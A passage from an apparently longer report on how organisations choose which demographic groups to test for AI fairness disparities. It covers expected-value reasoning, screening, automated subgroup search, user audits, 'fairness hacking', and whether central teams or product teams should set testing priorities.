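The team should test the 40% group first, and fix the near-certain disparity in the 95% group without waiting for a test. Ranking by expected harm correctly puts the 95% group first for attention, but that group needs repair more than measurement. A test is worth most, 21, when the chance of a disparity is 30%, because fixing it and leaving it alone then have the same expected loss.

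These values don't include the cost of the test. If each test costs 10, only the one for the 40% group is worth running, and the team would neither test nor fix the system for the 10% group. Members of that group could fairly object that the company saves the money while they bear the risk. If the team counts harm to them double, the value of their test rises from 7 to 17. Counting harm double for the other two groups would not change the value of their tests, because the team would fix those disparities even without a test.

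Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test detects 80% of real disparities and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases without one. It is then worth 11.5 for the 40% group and 4.25 for the 10% group. It is worth nothing for the 95% group, because there is still an 80% chance of a disparity after a negative result, so the team should fix the system whatever the result.

The chances are also guesses, and some wrong guesses matter more than others. A perfect test of the 40% group would still be worth more than one of the 10% group if the 40% group's true chance were anywhere from 11% to 76%. But if the 10% group's true chance were 26%, its test would be the most valuable of the three. A team can easily underestimate the chance by that much for a group that nobody has studied.

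Fixing a disparity without a test also assumes that the team knows what to repair. If it doesn't, it may need a test to look for the cause. Meanwhile, the team can warn users or have a person check the affected cases. After the repair, the team should measure the system's performance, since fixes don't always work.

### Screening many groups, then confirming a few

An organisation can improve these guesses with little extra work by running an exploratory evaluation on data it already has. The team behind the fraud detector, for example, could take last year's frozen accounts and compare how often the company reversed the freeze for customers of different ages, home countries and app languages. The groups with the highest reversal rates would become candidates for a confirmatory evaluation.

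Suppose the screen shows twice as many reversals for customers who use the app in Portuguese. They may send more money abroad, which the detector treats as suspicious. To check this, the confirmatory evaluation would compare Portuguese speakers with other customers who make similar transfers. It would also need new data, because the groups that look worst in a screen look that way partly by chance. If transfers abroad explained the gap, honest Portuguese speakers would still lose access to their accounts more often, but the team would know which part of the detector to change.

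Screening existing records misses anything the organisation doesn't record. In this example, it also misses people who never appeal, such as those who can't follow the appeal instructions. A group could therefore have few reversals because the detector treats it well or because its members rarely appeal.

### Automated search for failing groups

Software can check far more combinations than a person would think of. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Fairpriori*, describe a program that works upwards from single characteristics:

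1. Find every characteristic that enough people in the data share, such as "female" or "over 65".
2. Combine these into pairs, and keep the pairs that enough people share.
3. Continue with combinations of three, four and so on, until none is common enough.
4. Calculate the chosen fairness measure for each group that remains, and subtract the figure for the whole dataset.

The method is fast because a combination can't be more common than its parts. If too few people are over 90, the program can skip women over 90, migrants over 90 and every other subgroup of people over 90. The program also collects the numbers for the fairness measure while it counts people, which avoids a separate calculation for each group. Zhou and colleagues report that the method took seconds, while earlier tools took minutes.

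The same shortcut leaves out small groups. If the team sets the minimum group size at 1% of 10,000 people, the program never examines a group of 99, even if the system fails all of them. Lowering the minimum includes more groups but also produces more false alarms.

An automated search is also limited to the characteristics in the data. It could find the night-time loan applicants described earlier only if the lender had stored the time of each application. If the data doesn't include the right answer for each case, the search can compare the system's decisions across groups but not its mistakes.

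### Reports and audits by users

Users may notice failures that nobody recorded. A single complaint rarely shows whether a whole group has the same problem, so someone has to combine the reports. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test that updates as each report arrives to identify groups that suffer a disproportionate share of the harm. They tried it on data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects. In both, it found groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data originally used to identify them.

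*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems have had little impact because nobody designed them to combine reports. One of its examples is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, where splitting the reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) by demographic group could have confirmed sooner who was most affected.

Reports of harm are a poor guide when some groups report less than others. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a system harms 1,000 people in A, who report one harm in ten, and 2,000 people in B, who report one in fifty. The organisation receives 100 reports from A and 40 from B, and may conclude that A has the bigger problem. Dai and colleagues' method supports conclusions about the true rates of harm only when people's reporting meets certain conditions.

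An organisation can ask users to look for failures instead of waiting for complaints. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 students at an American university spent 40 minutes testing an image generator with a tool that displayed the results of two prompts side by side. They wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until they saw that the pictures of "Indian people" were much better quality. Ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI at work later reviewed the students' reports and said they could act on them.

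The students mostly looked at groups that researchers already study. Of the 205 affected-group labels they attached to reports, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. Nobody labelled a report with both age and income, or both disability and education. The tool showed which topics other users had neglected, and 12 of the 45 students said this encouraged them to try those topics. One of them chose disabled people as a topic for that reason. Most labels were still for race or gender, so an organisation that wants reports about other groups will probably have to ask for them or pay extra.

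Filtering user reports by majority vote can remove some of the most useful ones. The researchers asked 84 online workers whether they understood why each reporter found the pictures harmful, and on average about 80% did. In a few cases, all the researchers understood the harm but most of the workers did not. The researchers suspect that these reports came from members of marginalised groups that had few members among the workers. A team could keep such reports and ask someone from the relevant group to read them.

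What a user audit finds also depends on whom the organisation invites. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) notes that users often find biases in image generators that experts miss, but that research on user audits has largely neglected young people. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that existing audits can miss harms that come from how people interact with a personalised system. Two people who type the same question may get different answers because the system remembers different things about them, so short sessions with fixed prompts can miss these harms.

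### Affected people and domain experts

People who know a group well can explain why a system might fail it. A speech therapist could tell the summariser's team that some people who stutter pause in the middle of words, and that software may treat the pause as the end of a remark. The team could then test for that failure with a few dozen recordings.

Affected people may also choose a different test from the one a team would run by default. Of the 18 people in Luo and colleagues' study, 13 preferred to check intersectional groups and four preferred to check one factor at a time. Nobody's first choice was demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates for all groups, although Luo and colleagues describe it as the most widely used measure in fairness research. One participant with no training in AI raised a concern that a team could test, warning that comparing people with similar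 credit histories could hide unfairness to the young, because credit history depends partly on age.

The main obstacles are time and money. Deng and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which companies tried to involve domain experts in evaluating a model but failed because schedules didn't match and budgets were too small. Companies also struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups, partly because of limits on collecting demographic data. Many use crowdworking platforms instead. These platforms may not give the most productive results, according to *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which involved educators in Hawai‘i in designing audit tools.

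The annotators who label an AI system's training data see thousands of examples and may notice that the instructions don't fit some dialects or names. But Deng and colleagues found that annotators have few ways to tell the AI team about biased instructions. Giving them a place to report such problems would cost much less than hiring outside experts. Many annotators work under tight deadlines, though, and would need paid time to use it.

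Experts and affected people can miss things too. A therapist mostly meets people who seek therapy, and one person who stutters can't speak for everyone who does. The team can use their suggestions to decide where to look, but it still has to run tests to find out how common the failure is.

### Suggestions from language models

A language model can list direct stakeholders and possible harms in seconds, which makes it faster than the other methods. Deng and colleagues describe Farsight, a tool that researchers designed with ten practitioners to help people identify possible harms while they are still building a prototype.

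The best recent evidence on AI suggestions comes from a related task. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to look for failures in a shopping assistant, with and without AI help. One AI agent suggested things to try, another pointed out possible failures, and a third drafted the report. With this help, the average share of attempts that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of approaches.

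The suggestions also influenced, and sometimes narrowed, what people tried next. People often accepted the agents' judgements and draft reports with few changes. A team could reduce this influence by writing its own list of groups before it sees the model's. Four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed also wanted to know what the audit had covered, whether they could reproduce the failures, and how well the auditing agents worked.

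Park and colleagues did not test whether a model can name the groups that a system is likely to fail. A model trained on published text may well suggest gender and race first, since most of the research is about them. It may also have the same blind spots as the system under test, especially if both come from one developer. A model's suggestion is therefore a reason to run a quick screening test, but a group's absence from the suggestions is hardly any evidence that the group is safe.

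### The circle of evidence and funding

Many product teams have no budget for any of these methods. Participants told Madaio and colleagues that they would need evidence of harm to persuade their leaders to pay for a disaggregated evaluation, but they needed the evaluation to get that evidence. One team knew of several ways its product might treat people unfairly but doubted that this would persuade its leaders. Its manager wanted examples of tests that had found a disparity and led to a fix. Another manager said that extra tests would need more data or labels, and that no money had been set aside for either.

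In the worked case, the team could fix the near-certain disparity without a test. If leaders refuse to pay for any repair without proof, the team has to leave every untested disparity alone, and this changes which test is worth most. A perfect test saves 70 for each real disparity it finds, so it is worth 66.5 for the 95% group, 28 for the 40% group and 7 for the 10% group. The team therefore has to test the 95% group first, even though testing the 40% group would be more informative.

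Leaders do have a reason to be cautious. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 groups each have a 10% chance of a disparity and that a perfect test costs 10 per group. Testing all of them costs 200, and the two expected repairs cost another 60. Doing nothing leads to an expected 200 of harm, so testing everything costs more than it saves.

A small screening budget can change whether a test is worth its cost. Suppose a rough screen costs 1 per group and flags 60% of the groups with a real disparity and 20% of the groups without one. It flags about five of the 20 groups, and each of those now has a 25% chance of a disparity. At that probability, a perfect test is worth 17.5, well above its cost of 10.

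| Plan | Screening | Full tests | Repairs | Harm from unfixed disparities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Test all 20 groups | 0 | 200 | 60 | 0 | 260 |
| Screen, then test the flagged groups | 20 | 48 | 36 | 80 | 184 |

Leaders have to fund screening without demanding evidence first, because screening is what produces that evidence. They could approve a fixed amount each year and agree in advance that any group whose screening result is above a stated level gets a full test. They would still require evidence before a large expense, but a rough indication would be enough to fund the full test.

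This arrangement could backfire if leaders treat a screen that flags nothing as proof of fairness. In the example, the screen misses 40% of the real disparities, and a group it doesn't flag still has about a 5% chance of having one. The arrangement also does little for groups missing from the organisation's data unless part of the budget goes on user audits or interviews.

### Recording which groups were left out

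A team that tests five groups out of 20 should write down why it left out the other 15. Otherwise a later reader can't tell whether the team tested a group and found nothing, considered it and decided to wait, or never thought of it. These invented entries show what a useful record might contain:

| Group and system | Why the team isn't testing now | What would change that | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
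| People who stutter, meeting summariser | No recordings; guessed chance of a disparity 40% | A user group agrees to help | In 3 months |
| Dalits, CV screener in India | No safe way to store data on caste | An outside body can run the test with volunteers | In 6 months |
| Customers over 75, fraud detector | A screen of 300 people found no clear gap | More than ten complaints in three months | In 12 months |

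Different reasons call for different responses. The team can pay for more recordings, but to address the caste entry it needs a partner that people trust. If most entries give "no data" as the reason, data collection is holding back the organisation's testing.

Events such as a new version of the system, a launch in another country or a new use should prompt an early review. A fixed date for review is still necessary, because a group that never complains may never prompt an early one. The date should be sooner when the possible harm is severe or when the team's estimate is little more than a guess.

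Records can also become a formality. Deng and colleagues report that documentation of responsible-AI work has become more standard, and that some practitioners' performance targets now include it. But practitioners find it hard to keep the documentation current when models change quickly, and some worry that they are filling in forms only to comply with a rule. A short list with dates and named owners is more likely to stay current than a long report. Showing the list to user auditors could also help them choose what to test, since some students in *WeAudit* chose their topics after seeing what others had neglected.

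### Checking whether the result depends on the choices

A team that can choose its groups and measures after seeing the results can make almost any system look fair. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) distinguishes two ways to do this. The team can add or remove groups until the result looks right, or it can try several fairness measures and report only a favorable one.

They demonstrated both on a model that predicts how much medical care people will use. On race, four of 12 measures suggested bias against white people and the other eight suggested bias against Black people, so an engineer could have found a measure to support either conclusion.

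Testing more groups can also hide a disparity. On one measure, the share of true cases that the model identified, the gap between racial groups was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After the researchers corrected for comparisons across all 134 testable characteristics in the data, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The correction is appropriate for a search through all 134, but a company that already suspected a racial disparity could hide it by adding 133 characteristics that nobody had asked about.

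People can also disagree about measures in good faith. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high score. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the two groups, an imperfect program could not satisfy both standards. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of fairness hacking. The two sides disagreed about values, which more data on defendants would not have resolved.

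There is some evidence that practitioners choose measures to suit the result. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used a selection of them to argue that the model was fair.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the groups before looking at the data, labelling exploratory work as exploratory, and explaining the choice of measure. Teams that report several measures should explain why they dismissed the results of some. Researchers can also register their plans with a neutral party in advance. A product team could do something similar by sending a dated plan to a colleague outside the team.

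Even a team that follows this advice has to make choices that could reasonably have gone another way. A multiverse analysis repeats the evaluation with every combination of the plausible choices and shows how far the results differ. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied this method to models that predict which Americans have public health insurance. They trained 61,440 versions and evaluated each in 28 ways:

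- They compared every racial group separately, or combined everyone outside the white majority into one group.
- They kept all the racial groups in the test data, or left some out.
- They used all the test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles, San Francisco or US citizens only.

The fairness measure ran from 0, for equal error rates, to 1, for the largest possible gap. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores from different ways of evaluating the same model were at least 0.9 apart. One typical model scored 0.638 when the researchers used all the data and kept every group separate, but it scored 0 under some other ways of evaluating it. Combining all the minorities into one group consistently hid unequal treatment of some of them.

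These figures probably exaggerate how arbitrary an ordinary evaluation is. When groups are separate, the measure uses the largest gap between any two of them, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a few people can produce a score close to 1 by chance. Some of the 28 options also measure different things, since a model can work well in San Francisco and badly elsewhere. But the study shows that a single fairness score means little unless the reader knows which people it covers and how the tester grouped them.

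A product team can run a much smaller version. It might list two ways of grouping ages, three time periods and two reasonable measures, then choose its main analysis before running any of the 12 combinations. If all 12 show a disparity above the team's tolerance, the conclusion doesn't depend on those choices. If only the combinations that split people over 65 into two groups show it, the problem may lie with the oldest users, and the team can test them next with new data. It would be a mistake to go by the majority of combinations, because many results from an unsuitable measure don't outweigh a few from a suitable one.

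Larger analyses don't need to cover every combination. When Simson and colleagues looked at a random 1% of their 61,440 versions, they found that almost the same decisions had the most influence on fairness. The team can also vary the guesses behind its priority list. In the worked case, the 40% group stays ahead of the 10% group under most reasonable estimates, but doubling both the harm to the 10% group and its chance of a disparity would raise the value of its test to 24 and put it first.

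## Whether the organisation should set the priorities

If each product team decides which groups to test, the teams will probably produce different lists. Some of the differences will be sensible, because a fraud detector and a meeting summariser work badly for different people. Others will only reflect who took part in the decision. The organisation can reduce these arbitrary differences by giving part of the decision to a central team that sets fairness rules for all product teams or helps them with fairness. People disagree about how much the central team should decide, including the practitioners who most want its help.

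### Four ways to share the decision

The organisation can choose between four main arrangements. The last column shows how each might work for the team behind the invented meeting summariser.

| Arrangement | What the central team decides | What the product team decides | What the summariser's team might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding list | Which groups every team tests | How to run the tests | Test by sex, age and race, like every other team |
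| Central minimum | A few groups that every team tests | Which groups to add | Test by sex and age, and add people who stutter |
| Central procedure | The steps, the deadlines and who approves the result | Which groups to test | Choose people who stutter and give its reasons |
| Shared services | Which data, software and advice to offer | Whether to test, and for which groups | Borrow recordings of people who stutter, or do nothing |

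A binding list makes results easy to compare across products, as New York's fixed categories do across employers, but every team misses any group the list leaves out. Shared services let teams choose well, but also let them skip the test. An organisation can also combine arrangements, for instance by setting a minimum for its top-tier uses and only a procedure for the rest.

Product teams can't choose which system to test first. The fraud detector's team can rank the groups that its own product may harm, but it knows little about the benefits checker and can't say which of the two should get the company's only statistician. Somebody above both teams has to decide that. The dispute is about who should choose the groups within each system.

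### Microsoft's procedure

Microsoft's published rules are a detailed example of a central procedure. Version 2 of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) had a fairness goal for systems that might serve some demographic groups worse than others, where Microsoft could remedy the difference by building the system differently. A team with such a system had to:

1. Identify and prioritise the groups at risk of worse service, given the system's uses and the places where people would use it. These had to include groups defined by one factor and groups defined by several.
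2. Check whether its datasets covered those groups, and collect data to fill the gaps.
3. Write down the largest difference between groups that it would aim to allow, and any minimum level of performance for all of them.
4. Test the system, and reconsider the design if a group fell short.
5. Tell customers which groups might still get worse results.

Microsoft fixed the steps, but it left teams to choose the groups and the size of the acceptable difference. A team could in principle have followed all five steps by choosing two easy groups and allowing a large difference between them. The main safeguard was an impact assessment, which reviewers had to approve before development started. The team had to update the assessment at least once a year, and whenever it added an intended use or moved to a new release stage. If a use could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure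 them, or threaten their human rights, the team also had to report that use to Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) has a table for each fairness goal, which the team fills in separately for every intended use. The columns are for the people affected, the groups the team is prioritising, and how each group might be affected. The tables have no column for groups the team considered and left out.

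Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) describes an imaginary program that predicts how long surgical patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. Patients on low incomes may have a history of short stays for financial reasons, so the program could predict short stays for them even when they are seriously ill. The guide treats this as unfair allocation. It also says, without explaining why, that the fairness goal for quality of service doesn't apply to the program. But the predictions could easily be less accurate for recent migrants whose medical records are in another country. A team that ruled out a fairness goal had to give a reason, but it didn't have to name any groups for that goal. Deciding whether a goal applied could therefore matter as much as choosing the groups.

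Version 2 is no longer current. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a "re-engineered" Standard, which more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped develop. It has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. Core requirements apply to every model, platform service or application, and scenario requirements apply to particular cases, such as AI agents. The report's outline of the new Standard doesn't mention how teams choose demographic groups, and neither does the shorter announcement, Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026). The five steps above are therefore evidence of how a central procedure can work, but Microsoft's teams may not follow them today.

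### The case for a company-wide list

Some practitioners want more direction than a procedure gives them. In Madaio and colleagues' workshops, the applied scientist on the text-prediction team said that the number of possible factors was almost infinite, and asked for a company-wide list of the factors that every product had to work well for. "Throw all the linguists and all the researchers at it," the scientist said. A manager on the same team said that none of its fairness problems were specific to its product, and that it was working out from scratch something other teams must need too.

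Madaio and colleagues also suspect that participants may have wanted the company to take responsibility for the priorities because they were so unsure what those should be. That wouldn't make the request unreasonable. Arguably, a senior manager, rather than a developer who had 90 minutes to think about it, should have to defend the decision to leave a group untested.

The argument for central priorities has four premises:

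1. Product teams face largely the same question.
2. The central team has more expertise than any one product team.
3. Teams that choose for themselves drift towards groups that are easy to test.
4. Teams can adapt a central list to their own product.

Shared questions and central expertise mainly save work, so they would justify central advice just as well as central rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that twelve teams would each need three weeks to research a list of groups, for a total of 36 weeks. If a central team spends ten weeks on one list and each product team spends a week adapting it, the total is 22 weeks. The case for making anything compulsory rests on the claim that teams drift towards easy groups, since teams that already chose well would need only the help. If teams have to adapt the list, it can't be fully binding. So even if all four premises are true, they support a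 minimum or a required starting point, not one fixed list for everybody.

### Do teams face the same question?

The applied scientist who asked for the list also pointed out the main difficulty, which is that company-wide guidance on fairness is hard to write because the answer depends on the task, the situation and the design of the interface. Accent matters for a meeting summariser but hardly at all for a fraud detector that processes only transactions. Country matters too, and Microsoft's guide acknowledges that the groups to consider vary with the system and the place. Madaio and colleagues add that companies that expand into many markets to save costs may define each group in a single way that doesn't fit every country.

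The scientist suggested using the same list for every product but letting each team set its own order. A team would miss a requirement only if it had neither tested a listed group nor "at least considered and prioritized" it. A manager on the text-summary team similarly suggested thinking about factors for the whole company first, then checking whether each would matter in every type of model, and matter equally.

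This works because considering a group takes far less time than testing for it. With a list of 20 groups and the 36 use cases from the earlier example, teams would have 720 combinations to consider. At five minutes each, that is 60 hours for the whole organisation. Testing all 720 at one week each would take nearly 14 years of work.

Five minutes may be too few for the less obvious cases, however. The scientist pointed out that skin colour might not affect how somebody uses a product's interface but could still affect their life in ways that make the product serve them differently. A team building a text predictor could rule out skin colour in seconds and never check whether the product handles the way some darker-skinned users write.

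Differences between countries are easier to handle if the central list names factors and local staff fill in the groups. "Inherited social status" would mean caste in India, while a team in Finland might find nothing to enter. Staff in each market would list different dialects under "variety of the language". The central team would need to know only that such differences tend to matter. This answers most of the objection if the central list is a set of things to consider, but not if it is a binding list of groups to test.

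### Expertise and interests

Product teams lack knowledge that a central team could provide. The manager on the text-prediction team said the team had no expertise in most of the languages its product supported. The applied scientist thought the team's first attempts at collecting demographic data were nowhere near ready to help anyone else.

A central team can also pass on what one product team has learned. According to *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022), the company's work on speech-to-text raised hard questions about how to collect data from communities respectfully. The company also learned to bring in experts early, partly to understand why performance varied. Microsoft then wrote the approach into its Standard for every team to follow.

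Shared data could save even more than shared advice. A member of the résumé team wanted the company to set up a "data clearinghouse", from which any team could borrow datasets for fairness tests. The earlier test with error rates of 10% and 15% needed about 680 volunteers from each of two groups. Twelve teams running that test would need about 16,320 volunteers if they recruited separately, but about 1,360 if they shared a panel. The saving is smaller in practice because one person's data won't suit every product. Teams can use a voice recording to test a dictation program and a meeting summariser, but not a fraud detector.

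The more serious objection is that the organisation may set priorities for commercial reasons. Madaio and colleagues draw on management research that gives two reasons for paying attention to a stakeholder: it may help the company's performance, or it may be the right thing to do. Most of the choices they heard about in the workshops seemed to be commercial, so they are sceptical that guidance from the same companies' headquarters would reflect what marginalised groups need. A central list could easily copy the market tiers, putting groups in the United States first and leaving out speakers of a Tier 3 language.

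Defenders of central priorities can reply that product teams have commercial motives too, and stronger ones. A product manager who finds a disparity may miss a launch date, while the central team has no launch of its own to protect. So the objection is more a reason to distrust the whole company than to prefer its product teams. But a biased central list does more widespread damage, because one mistake in it affects every product, whereas twelve teams are unlikely to all forget the same group.

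The organisation can limit that risk by publishing the list with the reasons for each entry and asking outsiders to nominate groups. It could also check whether the list includes anyone who doesn't buy its products, such as people whose transfers a fraud detector wrongly blocks.

### Easy groups and ticked boxes

Only some of the evidence supports the claim that teams drift towards easy groups. In the workshops, one team made a weak choice, speakers of British English, because it was easy, and another made a good choice, people who dictate their résumés, for the same reason. Yan and colleagues' interviews with recommender engineers support the claim more strongly, since the engineers mostly dealt with the easy issues.

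A compulsory list can make teams consider groups that are hard to reach, but it doesn't ensure that they test those groups carefully. Suppose every team must test for people over 75. A team in a hurry could find 30 of them, see no significant difference and record the test as done, although a test of that size would miss most disparities. The list would then do some harm, because the team would have a document that appears to show its product is fair. To prevent this, the central team has to specify how precise a result must be and accept "not yet tested" as an answer.

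A minimum can also become a maximum. If each team has time to test five groups and the central minimum contains five, no team will add a sixth, so the organisation has in effect chosen the whole list. A minimum of two would leave each team time to test three more groups that matter to its particular product.

Procedures also encourage box-ticking. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) reports on interviews by the communication researcher Sanna Ali, who favours formal reviews but sees a risk that a product team might tick off the steps it is willing to take and ignore those that would require real thought about ethics. With Microsoft's template, such a team could fill every cell of the fairness table with plausible sentences in half an hour.

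Spot checks partly remedy both problems. Suppose nine of the 36 use cases have assessments that nobody took seriously. A reviewer who picks six use cases at random and asks to see the work behind them has about an 85% chance of picking at least one of the nine. Teams that know this have some reason to do the assessments properly. But spot checks catch empty assessments more easily than mediocre ones, and the reviewer needs enough authority for what they find to have consequences.

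### Authority without a queue

Many central teams don't have the authority to set priorities. Ali interviewed 25 people at technology companies with between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. The companies had published principles, but the people responsible for them had to rely largely on persuading product teams one at a time. Ali compares their situation to that of a school principal who announces a policy but has little control over what happens in each classroom.

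Products reached the market without the ethics team's advice for several reasons. Some product teams didn't want to work with the ethics team, which couldn't force them to. Others asked for help so close to launch that there was time for only a few of the necessary fixes. Some believed fairness would conflict with other goals, such as keeping users engaged. Ethics workers sometimes asked for a launch to be delayed, and the manager in charge refused.

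Ali heard mainly from people who worked on ethics. A product manager might describe the same events as late or impractical advice. But the engineers in Yan and colleagues' study, who received such advice, agreed that they usually had the last word. The workshop participants thought that support from senior business leaders would change this. One said that when those leaders treat fairness as important, it "trickles down" to immediate managers, who otherwise show little interest in discussing it.

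Giving the central team a veto creates the opposite problem, because every decision has to wait for it. Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. If each of the 2,500 took two working days, an invented figure, they would take 5,000 days a year and occupy about 22 people full-time. Microsoft says it keeps this manageable by asking employees a few factual questions about their product and then automatically sending them the requirements that apply. Like any system of tiers, this needs outside checks on the answers.

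The approval queue matters most when teams want to adapt a central list. If teams can remove groups without permission, some will remove all but the easy ones, but if every change needs permission, they may wait weeks to make an obvious one. A sensible compromise is to let teams add groups freely but require approval to remove one from a top-tier use. The invented organisation has six top-tier uses, so with a list of 20 groups the central team would review at most 120 removals, compared with 720 if every use required approval.

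Ali also recommends rewarding product teams for cooperating, since persuasion alone is easy to ignore and companies are unlikely to stop releasing products quickly. Some interviewees suggested bonuses for teams that make a product less biased or withdraw one with a serious problem. But a bonus for reducing bias could tempt a team to test where it expects an easy improvement, which would bring back the drift towards easy groups. Rewarding teams for well-chosen tests, whatever the result, would avoid that.

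### Mixed arrangements in practice

Most experts who write about managing responsible AI recommend a mix of central and local control. For *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 12 experts whether one specific function should manage responsible AI. Half agreed or strongly agreed, and 11 of the 12 mentioned central management in their written answers.

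The 92% does not measure support for central control, because an expert could mention central management in order to limit it. Most of the panel wanted a central team to set standards and the people building each system to apply them. David Hardoon, who runs a data company and strongly agreed with the statement, still thought that each function should put the rules into practice itself. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed. She argued that sending every project through the same checks becomes a disadvantage when a project is complex, and that local management makes better use of each unit's expertise.

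Twelve opinions are too few to settle the question, and several of the panellists run responsible-AI programmes, so they have some stake in the answer. The panel was also discussing responsible AI in general, which includes privacy and security. A person could reasonably want a central team to handle legal compliance but want product teams to choose which groups to test.

The article's practical advice is more useful than the percentages. It recommends defining what the central team can decide, because otherwise the team will have responsibility without authority. It also describes a trade-off in the team's scope. A team accountable for every use of AI in the company will become a bottleneck, but one accountable only for recognised AI projects will miss risks elsewhere, such as the summariser that arrived in an update to the office software.

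*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) assesses a multinational that had central principles but little central enforcement. The company had more than 50 business units in retail, hospitality and other industries. Headquarters had issued a charter covering fairness, explainability and privacy, and each unit had to work out how to comply. Headquarters was still developing a way to check compliance.

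The results varied widely between units. Some included fairness measures when they evaluated a model, while others looked only at performance. Teams had tools from headquarters for assessing fairness but often didn't know which measures mattered for their use case. The charter's influence in a unit depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether somebody there championed it. When a system caused a problem after release, the unit might deal with it alone, and others didn't reliably learn from it.

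This suggests that a charter and a toolkit aren't enough to produce consistent testing. It doesn't show that central rules would do better, because every unit had the same arrangement. The company's own staff chose which systems to assess, starting with frequently used or high-risk ones, such as product recommendation and sales forecasting. The researchers relied on interviews, written answers and documents, and didn't measure the fairness of any system. Five of the nine researchers work for the luxury group LVMH, so the study isn't fully independent.

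From these findings, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues developed a framework called ARGO, which has three layers:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared foundation | Headquarters | Principles, standard forms, a checklist for spotting high-risk uses, basic legal guidance, and a statement of who is responsible for what |
| Advice and tools | Headquarters | Fairness software, training, and a way for units to report tools that don't work for them |
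| Local implementation | Each business unit | Applying the tools, monitoring systems, reviewing its own work and reporting incidents |

Of the four arrangements, ARGO combines a central procedure with shared services. It sets minimum practices, such as documenting every model, but its shared foundation contains no list of demographic groups. A company could adopt all three layers and still have to decide whether headquarters or the units choose which groups to test. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues argue that the framework avoids both the bottlenecks of central control and the inconsistency of leaving everything to the units. They haven't tested the framework, so this is only a reasonable prediction.

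They observed that people were more open when they saw the assessment as a chance to learn, and likely to become defensive when they thought somebody was looking for their mistakes. A central team that checks boxes at random and can also block a launch will find it hard to seem like a friendly adviser. A large organisation might therefore have different people do the checking and the advising, so that a product team can ask for help with a weak test without reporting itself.

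None of these studies compares the disparities that teams find under different arrangements. An organisation with enough teams could make the comparison itself by randomly assigning half of them a central minimum and the other half only a procedure, with the same amount of time for testing. Counting the disparities each half found wouldn't be enough, since teams with a list may find more problems in listed groups and fewer elsewhere. Someone would also have to test a random sample of the groups each team left out, to see what it had missed. With twelve teams, only a very large difference would be distinguishable from chance.

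### Priorities from outside the company

If the main worry about a central list is the company's commercial interest, moving the decision from product teams to headquarters does little to remove that interest. A regulator or the people affected could set some of the priorities instead.

A regulator, unlike a company, can require competing companies to test for the same groups. A team that spends six weeks testing for speakers of a minority dialect is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to do the same. But a legal list is slow to change and has to fit thousands of products that the regulator has never seen, so the objection about relevance applies to it even more strongly than to a company's own list. Regulators may do better to require tests for a short list of groups and make companies publish which others they considered and why they left some untested. A reader in Mumbai could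 then notice that caste was missing, even if no official had thought of it.

People who belong to the affected groups know things that neither headquarters nor a regulator does. Microsoft's 2022 Standard recommended that teams discuss the risks with them, for instance through a "community jury". Madaio and colleagues see such involvement as a possible counterweight to business priorities. They don't think hiring more people from marginalised groups is a sufficient substitute, because a company can ignore such employees, treat them as tokens or dismiss them. They also warn against consultation that takes people's time and knowledge and gives them nothing in return.

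Affected people are better placed to nominate groups for testing than to rank them. Someone who stutters can explain what it is like when software cuts them off, but has no special knowledge of how a CV screener treats Dalits. If several groups compete for the same tests, the best-organised one may win, much as loud complaints win when a company fears bad publicity. Instead of asking affected people to rank groups, the company could let them choose some of its tests. If it can afford ten tests a year, it might let a paid outside panel choose two, and it could promise to run those two and publish the results. The panel should include people from groups that have no organisation to speak for them, which takes effort to arrange.

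Madaio and colleagues would also let affected people discuss whether a proposed system should exist at all, which listing groups to test doesn't settle. This kind of consultation is slow, and a company that enters ten countries in a year can't do it well in all of them. To consult people well, the company would have to launch in fewer places at a time, but participants from every team in the workshops described pressure to expand into more.
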